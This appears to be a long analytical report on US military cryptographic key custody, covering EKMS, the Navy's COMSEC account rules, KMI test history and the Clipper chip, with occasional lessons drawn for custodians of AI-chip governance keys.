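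Benign fill goes further by delivering keys as what the Navy calls benign data, which "cannot be compromised by human access to the data". The key processor and the receiving equipment use FIREFLY to set up a shared key, and the processor encrypts the radio key so that only that equipment can decrypt it. An operator may still carry the encrypted key in a fill device, but the device never decrypts it, so the operator gains nothing by copying it. If Whitworth's ships had used benign fill throughout, he would have gained nothing by photographing those keys.

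Benign fill works only if the receiving equipment can take part in the exchange, and many older radios could not. It also makes equipment registration more important, because if an insider can add a rogue device to the list of approved recipients, the system will encrypt a key for that device and deliver it. Benign fill also does not protect the key when it is generated.

### What EKMS fixed and what it left

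EKMS greatly reduced the number of people who could copy a key on its way to an account. Under the paper system, a clerk in a depot or an issuing office might have had a chance to photograph a key list. EKMS sent keys in encrypted packages, which such a clerk could not read. Accounts also needed fewer reserves, and managers could report electronically when they received or destroyed keys.

People often still had to carry keys physically over the last stretch, from the account to the radio. Iriarte (2015), in *Army units order cryptographic keys via a secure network*, quoted Kevin Walsh, who led the Army's key management product team, as saying that before KMI someone had to drive keys to units or the units had to send someone to collect them, "even in combat zones". Walsh was promoting the replacement, which gave him a reason to emphasize the old system's faults, but his description is consistent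 with the Navy's rule that Tier 3 gets its electronic keys through an account. A unit without its own key processor had to bring its fill device to someone who had one, or receive the key over the air.

In 2017 the U.S. Navy still had rules for paper keys, including printed key lists, one-time pads and punched tapes in canisters. It also had a procedure for reading a tape into the key processor. A key loaded this way can leak from the tape or from the electronic copy.

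EKMS gave less protection against trusted insiders at the end of the chain. A radio operator with an unlocked loader could still take a red key, and a loader can hold many keys at once. Fill devices keep an audit trail that a manager can upload and review, which could expose an unexplained transfer. But an operator with a legitimate reason to load a key might disguise the theft as a second attempt to fill the radio.

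Copies of some keys became harder to count. A paper key list usually had its own serial number, but an ordinary electronic symmetric key can have the number zero on every copy, because the software lets managers copy it as often as they need. Only keys marked "copy none, move once" have individual numbers. The Navy applies stricter rules to modern keys and forbids staff from copying them between devices, partly because a copy might survive after someone reported the key destroyed.

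## The rules of one COMSEC account

EKMS sent most keys as encrypted files, but each key ended up in an account, where a few named people were responsible for it. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1E*, which also describes the local computers and key processors, sets out the rules for those people, their safes and their records. It applies to Navy, Marine Corps, Coast Guard and Military Sealift Command accounts. The Navy issued it on 7 June 2017 to replace EKMS-1B, from April 2010.

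It isn't clear which manual governs Navy accounts now. Accounts that had already moved to KMI needed a separate supplement, according to the U.S. Navy's *EKMS for COs Handbook*, a short guide for commanding officers. For the Defense Department as a whole, STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (June 2026), a security checklist item, cites NSA policy manual 3-16, the national COMSEC policy and the department's own instruction. The time limits below are from 2017, and some may have changed.

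### The people who run an account

The commanding officer of the ship, base or battalion is responsible for everything in the account. An admiral or general can give the routine work to a senior staff officer but stays responsible for it. The commander appoints the account manager and the alternates by individual letter and authorises in writing everyone who has access to keys. A subordinate can't sign these documents for the commander "by direction". A new commander has 60 days to sign the appointment letters again.

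The account manager does the daily work of receiving, storing, issuing and accounting for keys. The US Navy wants the manager to be a US citizen in the armed forces or the civil service, not a contractor. An enlisted manager must be at least an E-6, a middle-ranking petty officer or sergeant. The manager needs a clearance that covers the most highly classified material the account may hold. Anyone removed from COMSEC duties for poor performance is ineligible. The manager normally reports to the communications officer, whose staff use many of the keys, but must also have direct access to the commander.

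Every account needs at least one alternate manager, who shares the responsibility equally and must be ready to take over at any time. An alternate can run the account for up to 60 days. If the manager is away longer, the commander must appoint a new manager. Managers take a 15-day course, before appointment if possible. Otherwise, Navy managers have 90 days to finish it and their alternates have 180. The Defense Department's checklist allows custodians six months, according to STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Training* (2026).

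The users are mostly work centres such as a ship's radio room, which the Navy calls local elements. Some local elements also issue keys to others, such as aircraft squadrons, and need their own alternate. If the users belong to a different command, the two commands sign an agreement that sets out who is responsible for what.

An account may also have a clerk, who may be a contractor. The clerk may do paperwork and act as the second person once a safe is open, but may not know the combinations or operate the key processor. A witness needs a clearance and written authorisation, and is as responsible as the manager for the accuracy of any report they both sign. Witnesses must see each item they count and watch the destruction of each item they certify as destroyed.

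Each commander must have a procedure for noticing and reporting significant changes in the lifestyle, finances or disciplinary record of people with access to keys. This duty looks like a response to cases such as Walker's. The procedure depends on colleagues being willing to report a friend.

### Accountability codes

Each COMSEC item has an accountability legend code, which sets the minimum records that people must keep for it. The organisation that produces the item assigns one of five codes, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The table gives the U.S. Navy's rules.

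| Code | Form | Who tracks it | Record of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | The central office of record, by serial number, from production to destruction | Always required, and reported to the central office |
| 2 | Physical | The central office of record, by quantity, from production to destruction | Always required, and reported to the central office |
| 4 | Physical | The account, by quantity, after it reports the first receipt to the central office | Required locally for Secret and Top Secret items, optional below that |
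| 6 | Electronic | The central office of record, from production to destruction | Always required, and reported to the central office |
| 7 | Electronic | The account that generated it | Required locally for Secret and Top Secret keys, optional below that |

Tracking by serial number catches errors that tracking by quantity misses. Suppose two ships each hold five copies of a manual and swap one copy without recording it. Both inventories still balance under code 2, because each ship has five copies, but they fail under code 1, because each ship has a copy whose number is on the other ship's list. If an unauthorized person is later found with one of those copies, only the code 1 records will show who should have had it.

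An item's code does not depend on its classification, which determines how people store and handle it. An unclassified item can be code 1, with continuous central tracking, while an account can generate a Secret key as code 7 and keep the only records of it. When a manager reads a physical key into the key processor, code 1 becomes code 6 and code 4 becomes code 7, so the electronic copy keeps the same level of tracking.

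The manager needs a signed hand receipt for everything issued to users, whatever its code. The central office knows only that the account holds an item. The file of hand receipts is the only record of which radio room or squadron has the item, so the manager has to keep physical control of the file.

### Two-person integrity

After the Walker case, the Navy applied two-person integrity to classified keys. By 2017 it required this only for Top Secret keys, though local commanders could ask for more. One person could therefore handle a Secret key alone, as Whitworth had handled his key lists.

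The U.S. Navy's two-person rule requires each person to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures, so someone who doesn't understand the task can't serve as the second person. The rule covers Top Secret keys on paper or tape, devices that hold an unencrypted Top Secret key, and equipment from which someone could extract one. It doesn't cover encrypted copies of these keys. Whenever covered material is out of its safe, both people must keep it and each other in constant view.

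#### Combinations

A typical two-person safe has a lock that opens only when people enter two different combinations. Only the manager and alternates may know the combinations, and no one may know both, set both, or test both after a change. Holders must change a combination when someone who knows it no longer needs access, after a repair or a suspected exposure, and at least every two years.

If an account has only one manager and one alternate, the safe stays shut whenever either is away. The Navy therefore strongly recommends two more alternates for Top Secret accounts, so that two people know each of the safe's two combinations. The account can then keep working when any one person is on leave, but it needs four trained and cleared people for one safe.

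The arrangement for emergencies is weaker. A command must keep a record of each combination in a different safe. Staff wrap each record in aluminium foil, seal it in a tamper-evident envelope, and inspect the envelopes at least monthly. But the envelopes for A and B may be in the same container behind a single lock, so a person who can open it could learn both combinations, and the broken seals might go unnoticed for weeks. The commander can also order someone to open a safe in an emergency. Two people must be present, and afterwards those responsible for the safe must count everything in it and change the combinations.

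#### PINs for the key processor

Each manager and alternate has a separate PIN for the key processor and a password for the PC attached to it. They change the PIN at least every 90 days. The PC locks an account after three failed login attempts.

One operator can generate a Top Secret key alone, because the key stays encrypted. The processor outputs the key in red (unencrypted) form only when two people with the right privileges take part. The crypto-ignition keys that unlock the processor don't need two-person storage, since they are useless without a PIN and the software records what each operator does, but creating one for a Top Secret account takes two people. A governance key could be protected in the same way, by a signing device that works only after two people have authenticated themselves. This protection doesn't depend on both people paying attention, as a rule that they must watch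 each other would.

#### Exceptions

Marine tactical units, special forces, bomb disposal teams and some other mobile units are exempt from the two-person rule while operating in the field. Communications staff who deploy with an admiral away from headquarters are also exempt. Aircrews need two people for a loaded fill device only until it reaches the flight line, and one person can carry it there in a box with two-person locks. Repair shops and laboratories are exempt if they don't handle operational keys.

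Locks or cameras can also replace the second person. If someone could extract a Top Secret key from a machine, the command can put the machine in a cage with two locks, fix locked metal bars across the equipment rack, or have someone watch it constantly on video. None of these is needed if the key can't be extracted.

The exemptions make sense, since a patrol may not have two cleared people to spare, but they make the rule weakest where the enemy is most likely to capture a key.

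### A Top Secret key from delivery to destruction

Suppose a frigate shares a radio network with an allied navy, and the key for May is on punched tape in a sealed canister. The tape has 31 segments, one for each day. The key is Top Secret and has accountability code 1. By 2017 the U.S. Navy no longer approved requests for new tape for US-only use, but tape was still possible for keys shared with allies.

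**Receipt.** The manager and another cleared person collect the package from the military courier service. The outer wrapping doesn't show that there is a key inside, and the inner wrapping is marked for the account manager only. They check the package for tampering and compare the contents with the transfer report that came with it. The manager reports the receipt to the central office, and the two of them lock the canister in the two-person safe. It stays there as reserve material, separate from keys in use and keys awaiting destruction.

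**Issue.** When the radio room needs the key, the manager checks that the operators have written authorisation and have signed the Defense Department's form for access to cryptographic information. Two managers or alternates open the safe, one who knows combination A and one who knows combination B. Two people from the radio room sign the hand receipt, because a physical Top Secret key needs two signatures (a Secret one normally needs one). If either signer leaves the ship for more than 30 days, the manager has to record the canister as returned and issue it again.

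Each day two operators pull out the current segment and load it into the radio. They must destroy the segment as soon as possible after the day ends, and always within 12 hours. If the key changes at midnight, they must destroy the segment for 10 May by noon on 11 May. If a holiday lasts more than 72 hours, the limit extends to the next working day. The commander can extend the life of a key by up to two hours to finish a transmission, but a longer extension needs the controlling authority's approval.

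Operators can wait to destroy segments that are still in the canister. If the radio room uses the network on 1 May and not again until 20 May, the 18 segments in between can stay there. On 20 May the operators have to pull them out to reach the current segment, and must then destroy them.

**Inventory.** The account counts everything it holds every six months, as it did under the paper system, and again whenever the commander or account manager changes. The central office requests each six-month count and reconciles the results. If the count falls in May, two people in the radio room must look at the canister and sign for it. They can confirm that it is there but can't tell whether anyone has photographed a segment.

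**Supersession.** The May edition is superseded on 1 June, and the radio room has 12 hours to destroy whatever remains of it. If the canister had never left the manager's safe, the deadline would be five days after the end of the month of supersession. This longer deadline lets the manager destroy unissued keys in one monthly session, but it also allows expired keys to stay in the safe for weeks, where they would still be useful to a thief who had recorded the old traffic.

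**Destruction.** Two cleared people destroy the tape together. It is made of layers of paper and polyester, so ordinary cross-cut shredding isn't enough. They have to burn it to white ash or put it through an NSA-approved disintegrator. They then check that the canister is empty and punch holes in both sides. A ship's crew that can't do either at sea may shred the tape and scatter the pieces in the ship's wake, at least 12 nautical miles from land, if the commander thinks an enemy is unlikely to recover them. The two people complete the destruction record immediately afterwards. The manager includes it in a report sent to the central office at least monthly, and the entry for that canister closes.

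Electronic keys have different rules. A single manager can delete a key stored on the account's PC without a witness, because the software records who did it. Users delete their own copy from the loader, and two of them confirm this before signing the report. Someone also checks the loader's audit trail. The software shows the key as fully destroyed only after the manager has every user's report.

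Restoring a backup can bring back destroyed keys, a problem that paper keys did not pose. If the PC fails and staff restore its database from tape, they must again destroy every key they destroyed since the last backup. Anyone designing backups for a governance key would also have to work out how to retire a key permanently when an old copy can restore it.

### When someone suspects a compromise

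On 12 May an operator on the frigate comes back to the radio room and finds a colleague alone with the open canister. The colleague may only have ignored a tedious rule, but has had unsupervised access to that day's segment and the 19 after it.

The operator must report this immediately. The U.S. Navy requires users to notify both their own commander and the manager of the account that issued the key. On the frigate, the user and the manager have the same commander. The manager must also tell the commander immediately of any known or suspected incident. The commander is responsible for promptly sending an incident report and acting on it. If the cause was one person learning both combinations to a safe, the staff must change both and count the contents.

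The controlling authority or another evaluating authority decides whether the key is compromised, not anyone on the ship. The crew know most about what happened, but they have an obvious motive to conclude that it was harmless. They also can't easily judge how much replacing the key would burden everyone else on the network.

If the controlling authority decides that the key may be compromised, it can order an emergency supersession. It sends every holder a message listing the editions or segments they must stop using. Holders must normally destroy the superseded material within 12 hours of receiving the message, with the same allowance for long holidays as in routine destruction. They can then load the replacement if they have one, but some Marine units in the Gulf War did not.

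Selective replacement is awkward with tape. If the authority cancels only the segment for 20 May, operators can't reach it without pulling out the earlier segments, which they still need. They leave it in the canister and attach a copy of the authority's message to the outside with a rubber band, or put the canister and message in a plastic bag, so that nobody uses the segment by mistake. Operators can delete a single electronic segment from a loader, and they must do so within 12 hours or on the next working day.

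An emergency supersession can also change the dates of later editions. If the network starts the June key in May, the July key may have to start early too. The status dates in the account's software can then be wrong, and the Navy's monthly status report to every account is only a guide. Managers have to check for newer messages before they issue or destroy anything, because destroying a key the network has just started using would cut the ship off from the network.

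If material is part of an investigation, the NSA or the Navy's COMSEC organisation can order an account to keep it past its supersession date instead of destroying it quickly.

### Incidents and practices dangerous to security

The U.S. Navy distinguishes a COMSEC incident from a "practice dangerous to security". Judging by its examples, an incident is an event that may have exposed a key or left it uncontrolled, so someone outside the account may have to decide whether the key is compromised. A dangerous practice is a lapse that makes such an event more likely but doesn't in itself suggest that anyone has obtained a key.

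Incidents include losing a shipment, issuing a key without a hand receipt, and letting one person learn both combinations to a two-person safe. Dangerous practices include skipping a backup, keeping an old version of the key generation rules too long, and shipping a physical key with its dates of use still marked on it. The manager has to tell the commander about both immediately. For some dangerous practices, the account doesn't have to report any higher than the commander and only has to document them in its own files.

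The difference between an incident and a dangerous practice can be small. Leaving an expired key in the safe past its deadline is an incident. If the users destroyed their copies on time but the manager confirmed their reports too late for the monthly return, the account records this locally as a dangerous practice.

A separate category for small lapses lets commands record them without alerting everyone who shares a key. It also gives a command a reason to describe an embarrassing event as a small lapse and keep it in-house. The account must keep both kinds of report on file, so an auditor can at least check how it classified each event.

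### Audits and compliance

Every account has a formal audit every 24 months on behalf of the central office of record. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-3E* (2017) gives the criteria for both EKMS and KMI accounts. The Army's audits were similar. *Comsec Account Audits*, an older Army training text, describes a physical count of everything charged to the account, including items out with users, and checks of the account's records and internal procedures. The Army usually scheduled its audits in advance but could arrive unannounced. According to STIG Viewer, the Defense Department's own reviewers do a narrower check, in which they ask how the account is managed and look for written procedures and inspection reports.

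Between audits, the command checks itself. The commander inspects the vault and the places where people use keys at least once a quarter, and can delegate only two of the four inspections each year. The manager visits at least one group of users every month and assesses the whole account every six months using the auditors' criteria. Over two years, this comes to one audit, four self-assessments, eight inspections by the commander or a delegate, 24 visits to users and four routine inventories. The central office takes part in the inventories, but the account's own people do the counting. The audit is the only one of these 41 checks for which an outsider has to visit, so it matters who the auditors are.

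Naval Information Forces' *CMS Assistance and Audit* describes 11 audit and training teams around the world. A new auditor takes the managers' course and a seminar, observes one audit, and conducts two under supervision. Auditors repeat the seminar every three years. A senior command can also use its own certified auditors to inspect the accounts below it.

The same teams that audit accounts also train and advise them. The Navy pays for one training visit in each audit cycle and encourages managers to treat the team as their "right-hand asset". The teams' parent organisation also publishes the Navy's COMSEC policies and runs its central office of record, according to Naval Information Forces. Managers may be more willing to ask for help from people they know, but an auditor might be slow to criticise a procedure that a colleague recommended or a rule that the same organisation wrote.

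There is little public evidence of how well accounts comply. The audit criteria are easy to find, but pass rates and incident counts are not. Only the unit and the Navy's COMSEC organisation receive the results of training visits, unless the unit chooses to share them. The Navy's publications since 1981 do little to answer Boak's complaint that year that nobody could really determine how effective such procedures were.

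From experience, the U.S. Navy calls the commander's active involvement the "single common factor in preventing major insecurities", but it gives no figures. It also warns that accounts' failure to update their addresses and other details has badly delayed shipments and in some cases led to a loss of control over COMSEC material.

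## The Key Management Infrastructure

The Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) is the NSA's networked successor to EKMS. An account still has a manager, a safe and regular inventories, but the manager orders keys on an NSA-run website and collects them over a network. KMI became a major Defense Department programme in December 2004. The NSA authorised its full deployment in November 2019 and is still building the next version.

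Little is public about how COMSEC accounts perform in audits, but there is a long public record of KMI's test results. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office, publishes them as part of its job of telling Congress and the defence secretary whether military systems work in realistic conditions. Its duties are based on laws dating from 1983, according to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*. DOT&E approves most of the test plans and writes the assessments. The Joint Interoperability Test Command runs the KMI tests, with users from the armed services and civilian agencies.

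DOT&E judges effectiveness and suitability separately. A system is effective if people can do their work with it. It is suitable if an organisation can keep it running, which depends on reliability, training, spare parts and support. KMI has usually done better on effectiveness.

### Core nodes and client nodes

KMI's core nodes are central computers at NSA sites. They run the website, process orders and hold encrypted keys for accounts to collect. One of them, the Central Services Node, manages security and data for the whole system, according to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*. Accounts collect their keys from another, the primary services node. The first version of KMI had all its core nodes at one site, but by 2015 the NSA could switch to a backup.

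The client nodes are the workstations in accounts around the world. Each has an ordinary PC, a printer and a barcode scanner, plus two pieces of custom hardware. One is the Advanced Key Processor, which does all the node's cryptography. NIST's glossary entry *advanced key processor* lists three interfaces: one to the PC, one to fill devices, and one for the PC's secure connection to the primary services node. The processor can also generate keys by itself. The designers meant a client node to work on its own for six to nine months, long enough for a submarine patrol.

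The other custom device is a token that each user plugs in to log on. KMI then allows only the actions permitted for that user's role. The account manager is responsible for getting keys from the client node to radios and fill devices, according to NIST's *KOA manager (KOAM)*. The manager can designate agents, who collect encrypted keys for the account's equipment, according to NIST's *KOA agent*. The U.S. Navy also lists a platform administrator and a platform security officer among the roles in a KMI account. Judging by the titles, different people may run the computer and check its security.

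The NSA's planners compared KMI with keeping EKMS, modifying EKMS, and a more radical "transformational" design, and they chose to build the new system in increments. Increment 2, the version now in service, came in two parts called spirals. General Dynamics developed the first. SAIC received the contract for the second, and Leidos later succeeded it. The second spiral added support for the F-22 fighter and two military satellite systems.

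### One key order under both systems

Suppose again that 20 ships need a shared radio key that changes every day. Under EKMS, each ship's account collected its encrypted copy from a message server, and an operator carried the key to the radio in a fill device.

Under KMI, a person with the right role plugs in a token and places the order on the NSA's website, over the military's Secret network. The core nodes process the order. On each ship, the manager or an agent retrieves that ship's encrypted copy from the primary services node. KMI has to check with 100% accuracy that the key that arrives is the one the user ordered.

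After that, the two systems differ less. The Advanced Key Processor passes the key to a fill device, and an operator loads it into the radio. If the radio accepts only an unencrypted key, the operator has the same opportunity to copy it as under EKMS. For a ship with old radios, KMI changes the ordering, tracking and transport of the key far more than its transfer from the processor to the radio.

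KMI can deliver keys without an operator's help only if the equipment is new enough. A "KMI-aware" device connects to the network and receives keys or software directly, a method called over-the-network keying. If all 20 radios worked this way, nobody on the ships would need to carry a fill device. But few such devices may have existed when KMI entered service. As late as 2017, DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2* described new software that would let commercial companies build them.

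More of the old system also remained behind the website than a user would have noticed. In 2012, users could order asymmetric keys in KMI, but facilities outside it made them. In 2017, the programme office planned to drop the interface that would have automated requests to generate symmetric keys. According to DOT&E, the NSA's schedule still included work on a component of that interface in 2024.

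The first spiral had to serve accounts only over the Secret network. The second also had to reach them over the military's unclassified network, the public internet and the telephone system. The keys travel encrypted, which reduces the risk of using these networks. KMI must also keep an archive of certificates and of lists of revoked and compromised keys, so that people can still open old protected information. A custodian of governance keys would want a similar archive to establish, years later, whether a signature was valid when it was made.

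### Seventeen hours of downtime a year

According to the Department of Defense's *2016 Major Automated Information System Annual Report* (2016), KMI must be available at least 99.80% of the time, and the objective is 99.99%. The minimum allows about 17.5 hours of downtime a year, and the objective allows about 53 minutes. Both figures exclude interruptions in outside communications. If a ship loses its satellite link for a week, it can't order a key, but KMI's measured availability doesn't change.

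The requirement doesn't specify how the downtime may be distributed. KMI would meet the minimum if it were down for 20 minutes every week or for most of one day. The difference would matter a great deal to someone waiting for an emergency replacement key, but less for an operating licence that a chip renews several days before the old one expires.

The Defense Department reported that KMI met the minimum availability requirement in its first full operational test. Over the test's 33 days, the minimum allows 1.6 hours of downtime and the objective allows less than five minutes. A test of that length can reveal frequent breakdowns, but it can't rule out a rare outage long enough to use up a whole year's allowed downtime.

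### The tests from 2012 to 2019

In January 2012, six months before that first test, KMI exceeded its limits on cost and schedule. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff declared it essential to national security, and the Defense Department recertified it to Congress. The department also added a year to development, which put the decision on full deployment in April 2017.

The first full test of KMI ran from 9 July to 10 August 2012 at 17 sites across the United States. KMI worked much better than in earlier trials, the Advanced Key Processor did better than expected, and users preferred KMI to EKMS once their accounts had moved. DOT&E still found KMI unsuitable. The help desk wasn't ready to support users, the NSA lacked a mature process for keeping software versions consistent, and 5% of the tokens failed. Moving accounts from EKMS was slow because staff had to configure each account's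 network encryptor and private connection by hand, and there were errors in the data. DOT&E would call KMI only "potentially" effective until these migration problems were fixed.

Before the token failures, the programme office had run 120 tokens in a laboratory for a combined 86,000 hours, through cycles of temperature and vibration, to show with 80% confidence that they would average 10,000 hours between failures. A token that reliable, used eight hours a day on the 25 weekdays of the field test, would have about a 2% chance of failing. The laboratory may have tested for the wrong kind of wear. DOT&E asked for further trials in which testers switched the power on and off and repeatedly inserted the tokens, as users do.

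The test command tested KMI again from 14 January to 1 February 2013, at 13 sites and in the central infrastructure. This time DOT&E found it effective, suitable and secure. A team of network specialists had fixed the main problems with moving accounts, and the help desks coped. Tokens still failed because the redesigned ones weren't ready. The backup power supply at the NSA's facility was also too small for the core nodes and their redundant equipment, which contributed to availability problems during the test. The Pentagon approved the first spiral for full production on 19 June 2013, and the NSA finished enlarging the power supply in July.

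The second spiral was harder. Its first software release missed a July 2014 deadline after testers found structural faults in the database. Users from 22 accounts tried the software that September and found no high-priority faults, but DOT&E noted that NSA staff had trouble uploading and labelling software packages for distribution to accounts.

In April and July 2015, 69 account users from the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps, Navy and civilian agencies tested the release at scattered sites and liked it. The NSA also moved live operations to its backup site, as it would after a disaster. But at an Army depot, 26 new tokens, about one in ten, failed when staff first tried to set them up. DOT&E attributed the failures to manufacturing faults. After the programme office corrected them, the depot's overall failure rate for the two tests was 2.6%, or 52 of 1,978 tokens.

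The 2015 tests also exposed a conflict between regular security checks and the need for client nodes to work alone. The NSA had begun to require periodic re-verification of account holders, tokens, key processors and client computers, and KMI could cut off service without warning to an account that missed one. Together with automatic controls on software versions, this stopped client nodes from working alone for six to nine months as their designers had intended. Submarines, remote units and reservists were the worst affected. Re-verification is a sensible way to find a stolen token or a former employee who still has access, but here it could also lock out a legitimate user who had been at sea. An AI chip that stops working when it can't renew its licence could lock out legitimate users in the same way.

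DOT&E found the 2015 release effective with some problems, but not suitable. The Pentagon still authorised limited fielding that December, on condition that the NSA and the services work on the problems.

When the test command tried out the next release in June and July 2017, DOT&E considered KMI suitable for day-to-day work but not for long-term sustainment. Testers found seven "Priority 2" defects, which DOT&E wanted fixed before the release went into full use. The programme office had scheduled four operational tests in 13 months to reach a deployment decision by March 2018, and DOT&E complained that this pace was exhausting the users and the test team. It recommended delaying the last test until the remaining software was ready.

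An assessment in October and November 2017 found 15 high-priority defects, and the final test of Increment 2 went ahead in April 2018. DOT&E reported that one fault stopped the planned transfer of NATO accounts, and that the many others forced the programme office to fix the software and schedule a new test. DOT&E gave no verdict on effectiveness or security that year.

The new test took place in May and June 2019, and DOT&E found KMI effective, suitable and secure for continued use. An upgrade to Windows 10 caused almost no problems. Some Navy accounts and all NATO accounts still had trouble synchronising data when they transferred keys to accounts outside KMI, and security updates arrived slowly. The NSA authorised full deployment in November 2019, 31 months after the date set in 2012.

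Until March 2018, Pentagon officials outside the NSA decided whether KMI could move to its next stage. The Pentagon then delegated that authority to the NSA's senior acquisition executive, who approved the full deployment. The NSA, which designs and runs the system, now also decides when it is ready. DOT&E stayed independent but could only advise.

### Moving the accounts

The NSA had to move accounts from EKMS to KMI gradually, because each one had to transfer its keys and records, learn the new software and keep communicating with accounts that hadn't moved. DOT&E reported that 549 accounts had moved by October 2016: 235 in the Navy, 192 in the Air Force, 97 in the Army and 25 in defence agencies. It didn't give the total number of accounts, so the share still on EKMS isn't clear.

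The programme office had hoped to retire EKMS in 2017. But the Army couldn't move all its key managers on the unclassified network to the new system before December of that year, and some Navy ships would have to wait until 2018. DOT&E advised the NSA to prepare to keep EKMS running. Delays in the new system meant more years of staffing and repairing the old one. The two systems also competed for the same test facilities, which made further delay more likely.

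If a chip scheme changed its signing system, its custodian might similarly have to protect both the old and new systems until the last chip tied to the old key left service.

### What kept going wrong

Four problems recur in the test reports: unreliable tokens, too few experienced staff, weak long-term support, and a test system that didn't match the real one. Most of the published failures stopped or slowed authorized KMI users. None involved a key reaching the wrong person, although the cybersecurity findings are secret.

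Users need a working token to act, so a broken one takes away a legitimate user's access. This becomes more serious when several people have to act together. Suppose a signing key has five custodians, each with a token that has a 5% chance of having failed since its last use. If all five tokens must work, the custodians will be unable to sign about 23% of the time. If any three are enough, the figure falls to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that tokens fail independently, but the bad batch at the Army depot shows that they may not. Custodians with tokens from the same production run could lose access together.

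The NSA brought in extra staff for the 2018 and 2019 tests, so the favourable 2019 result was achieved with more people than KMI normally had. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E was still reporting recurring staff shortages. It had said in 2015 that the lack of experienced support staff went back through its 2014, 2013 and 2012 tests, although its 2013 summary had called the help desks adequate.

The quality of support also varied by user. In the 2019 test, the armed services' help desks did well enough. The NSA's help desk, which served defence agencies and users outside the Defense Department, had high staff turnover and didn't know the system well. Nearly all the customers of a chip licensing scheme would be outsiders, so the custodian would need support staff, including outside office hours, who can tell whether a renewal failed because of a software fault or because it was refused.

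Long-term support was weak in more ordinary ways. In 2015, the armed services asked the programme office to clear its growing backlog of serious faults before developing anything new. In 2017, the regional warehouses for spare parts were not fully stocked. The separate system for training new users was down for hours to days in each two-week class. Any large government computer system might have similar problems, but key custody lasts for decades, so a custodian needs to plan for maintenance before launch.

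The mismatched test system is probably the most worrying of the four. The NSA tests new KMI software on a separate copy of the system before installing it on the live one. DOT&E found in early 2017 that the NSA wasn't maintaining the copy to the same standard, and some testers couldn't log on because nobody had re-verified their roles. DOT&E made similar criticisms in its reports for fiscal 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. If the two systems differ, software can pass every test and still fail in service. A custodian of governance keys would face the same risk whenever it updated its signing software.

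### Increment 3

The NSA's acquisition executive approved development of Increment 3 in November 2020, a year after the full deployment of Increment 2. The NSA planned eight software releases to improve KMI and take over key delivery from EKMS Tiers 0 and 1, the central facilities that the new system still relied on. DOT&E has given both January and July 2021 as the start of development.

In April 2022, the programme office announced that it was already six months behind because new hardware was late and it had trouble configuring the system, according to DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)*, from its report for fiscal 2022. Later reports also list expanded requirements as a cause. In January 2023, the NSA changed the main contract to cover more work, in ten releases instead of eight.

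In September 2023, the acquisition executive set a new baseline for the programme that scheduled the full deployment decision for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). The programme had departed from its approved test plan because it had to replace ageing hardware before it could deliver new software. DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)*, from the fiscal 2023 report, warned that the schedule had too many activities running at once. DOT&E repeated the warning a year later, citing three years of delays.

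The expected dates moved from one annual report to the next:

| Report | First operational test | Revised test plan | Full deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E, fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Not mentioned | No date given |
| DOT&E, fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2027 |
| DOT&E, fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2027 |
| DOT&E, fiscal 2025 | October 2024 to January 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 or later |

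The last row comes from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). The test covered Release 0, which replaced old hardware and software. Users could order, generate and transfer keys, and DOT&E judged the system effective except for over-the-network keying, the feature meant to take people out of the last stretch of delivery. It worked at first, but an upgrade broke the connections. A test system identical to the live one might have revealed the fault earlier, though DOT&E didn't say so.

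DOT&E found Release 0 unsuitable. The test command and the armed services reported many problems with support, training and maintenance, and users had particular difficulty getting faults tracked and resolved. The complaints were much the same in 2012, when the first version of KMI had its first full test, but DOT&E no longer tells the NSA to make the test system match the live one. The hardware replacement was supposed to make the two match, though DOT&E hasn't said publicly that it did.

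Users tried Releases 1 to 7 in July and August 2025, and the test command carried out a smaller assessment in November. A fuller test was due in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, and a DOT&E report was to follow in the same year. The March report came too early to include the results of the fuller test, which would largely determine where Increment 3 stands in late 2026. Even if the programme keeps to its schedule, the full deployment decision could come as late as September 2027.

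The plan to absorb the old EKMS tiers has also become vaguer. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2022 report that Increment 3 would "subsume" the tiers' key delivery. A year later, it wrote that the NSA had intended the releases to be capable of that transition, and since then it has left the tiers out of its description. The change may only be editorial, but it would be unwise to assume that KMI has fully replaced EKMS, or will have when the NSA declares Increment 3 complete.

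### What remains classified

The public reports are summaries. DOT&E also wrote classified reports on Release 0 and on the tests of 2013, 2014 and 2015, which outsiders can't use to check its verdicts. The 2013 plans for keeping KMI running after a disaster are also classified, so the public knows the backup power supply was too small but not how the NSA would operate KMI without the building.

The cybersecurity results are the most important omission. In 2012, DOT&E couldn't judge KMI's security because a team of mock attackers hadn't finished its work. In 2013, it declared KMI secure and put the details in a classified annex. It left cybersecurity out of the 2014 assessment. The 2015 results are classified, and DOT&E later wrote that the test command hadn't been able to assess security fully that year without another simulated attack. In 2019, it again declared KMI secure. The public summaries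 don't describe how skilled the mock attackers were, what access they started with, or whether any of them played a corrupt account manager. The last omission is serious because insiders did the damage in the Walker case.

A one-word verdict still has some value, because DOT&E does publish unfavourable ones. The NSA also manages the Defense Department's public-key infrastructure, which issues the certificates that identify people and machines on military networks. DOT&E reported that the part serving machines was "not survivable" against attackers of moderate capability. The programme office fixed all the problems except one, but did no further operational cyber testing of that part before the decision on full deployment.

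In March 2026, KMI's Release 0 still had no security verdict. The test command had not yet carried out the cyber assessment, fourteen months after the main test ended.

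## The Clipper chip and government-held keys for commercial hardware

EKMS and KMI handle keys that protect the government's own communications. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed that the government also hold keys to other people's equipment. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip to encrypt calls on ordinary telephones, and two government agencies would keep what investigators needed to decrypt them. In this arrangement, called key escrow, a third party holds keys and releases them only when a condition is met. A state-held governance key for AI chips would likewise be a secret that matters to the hardware's owner, although it would authorise what a chip may do rather than decrypt messages.

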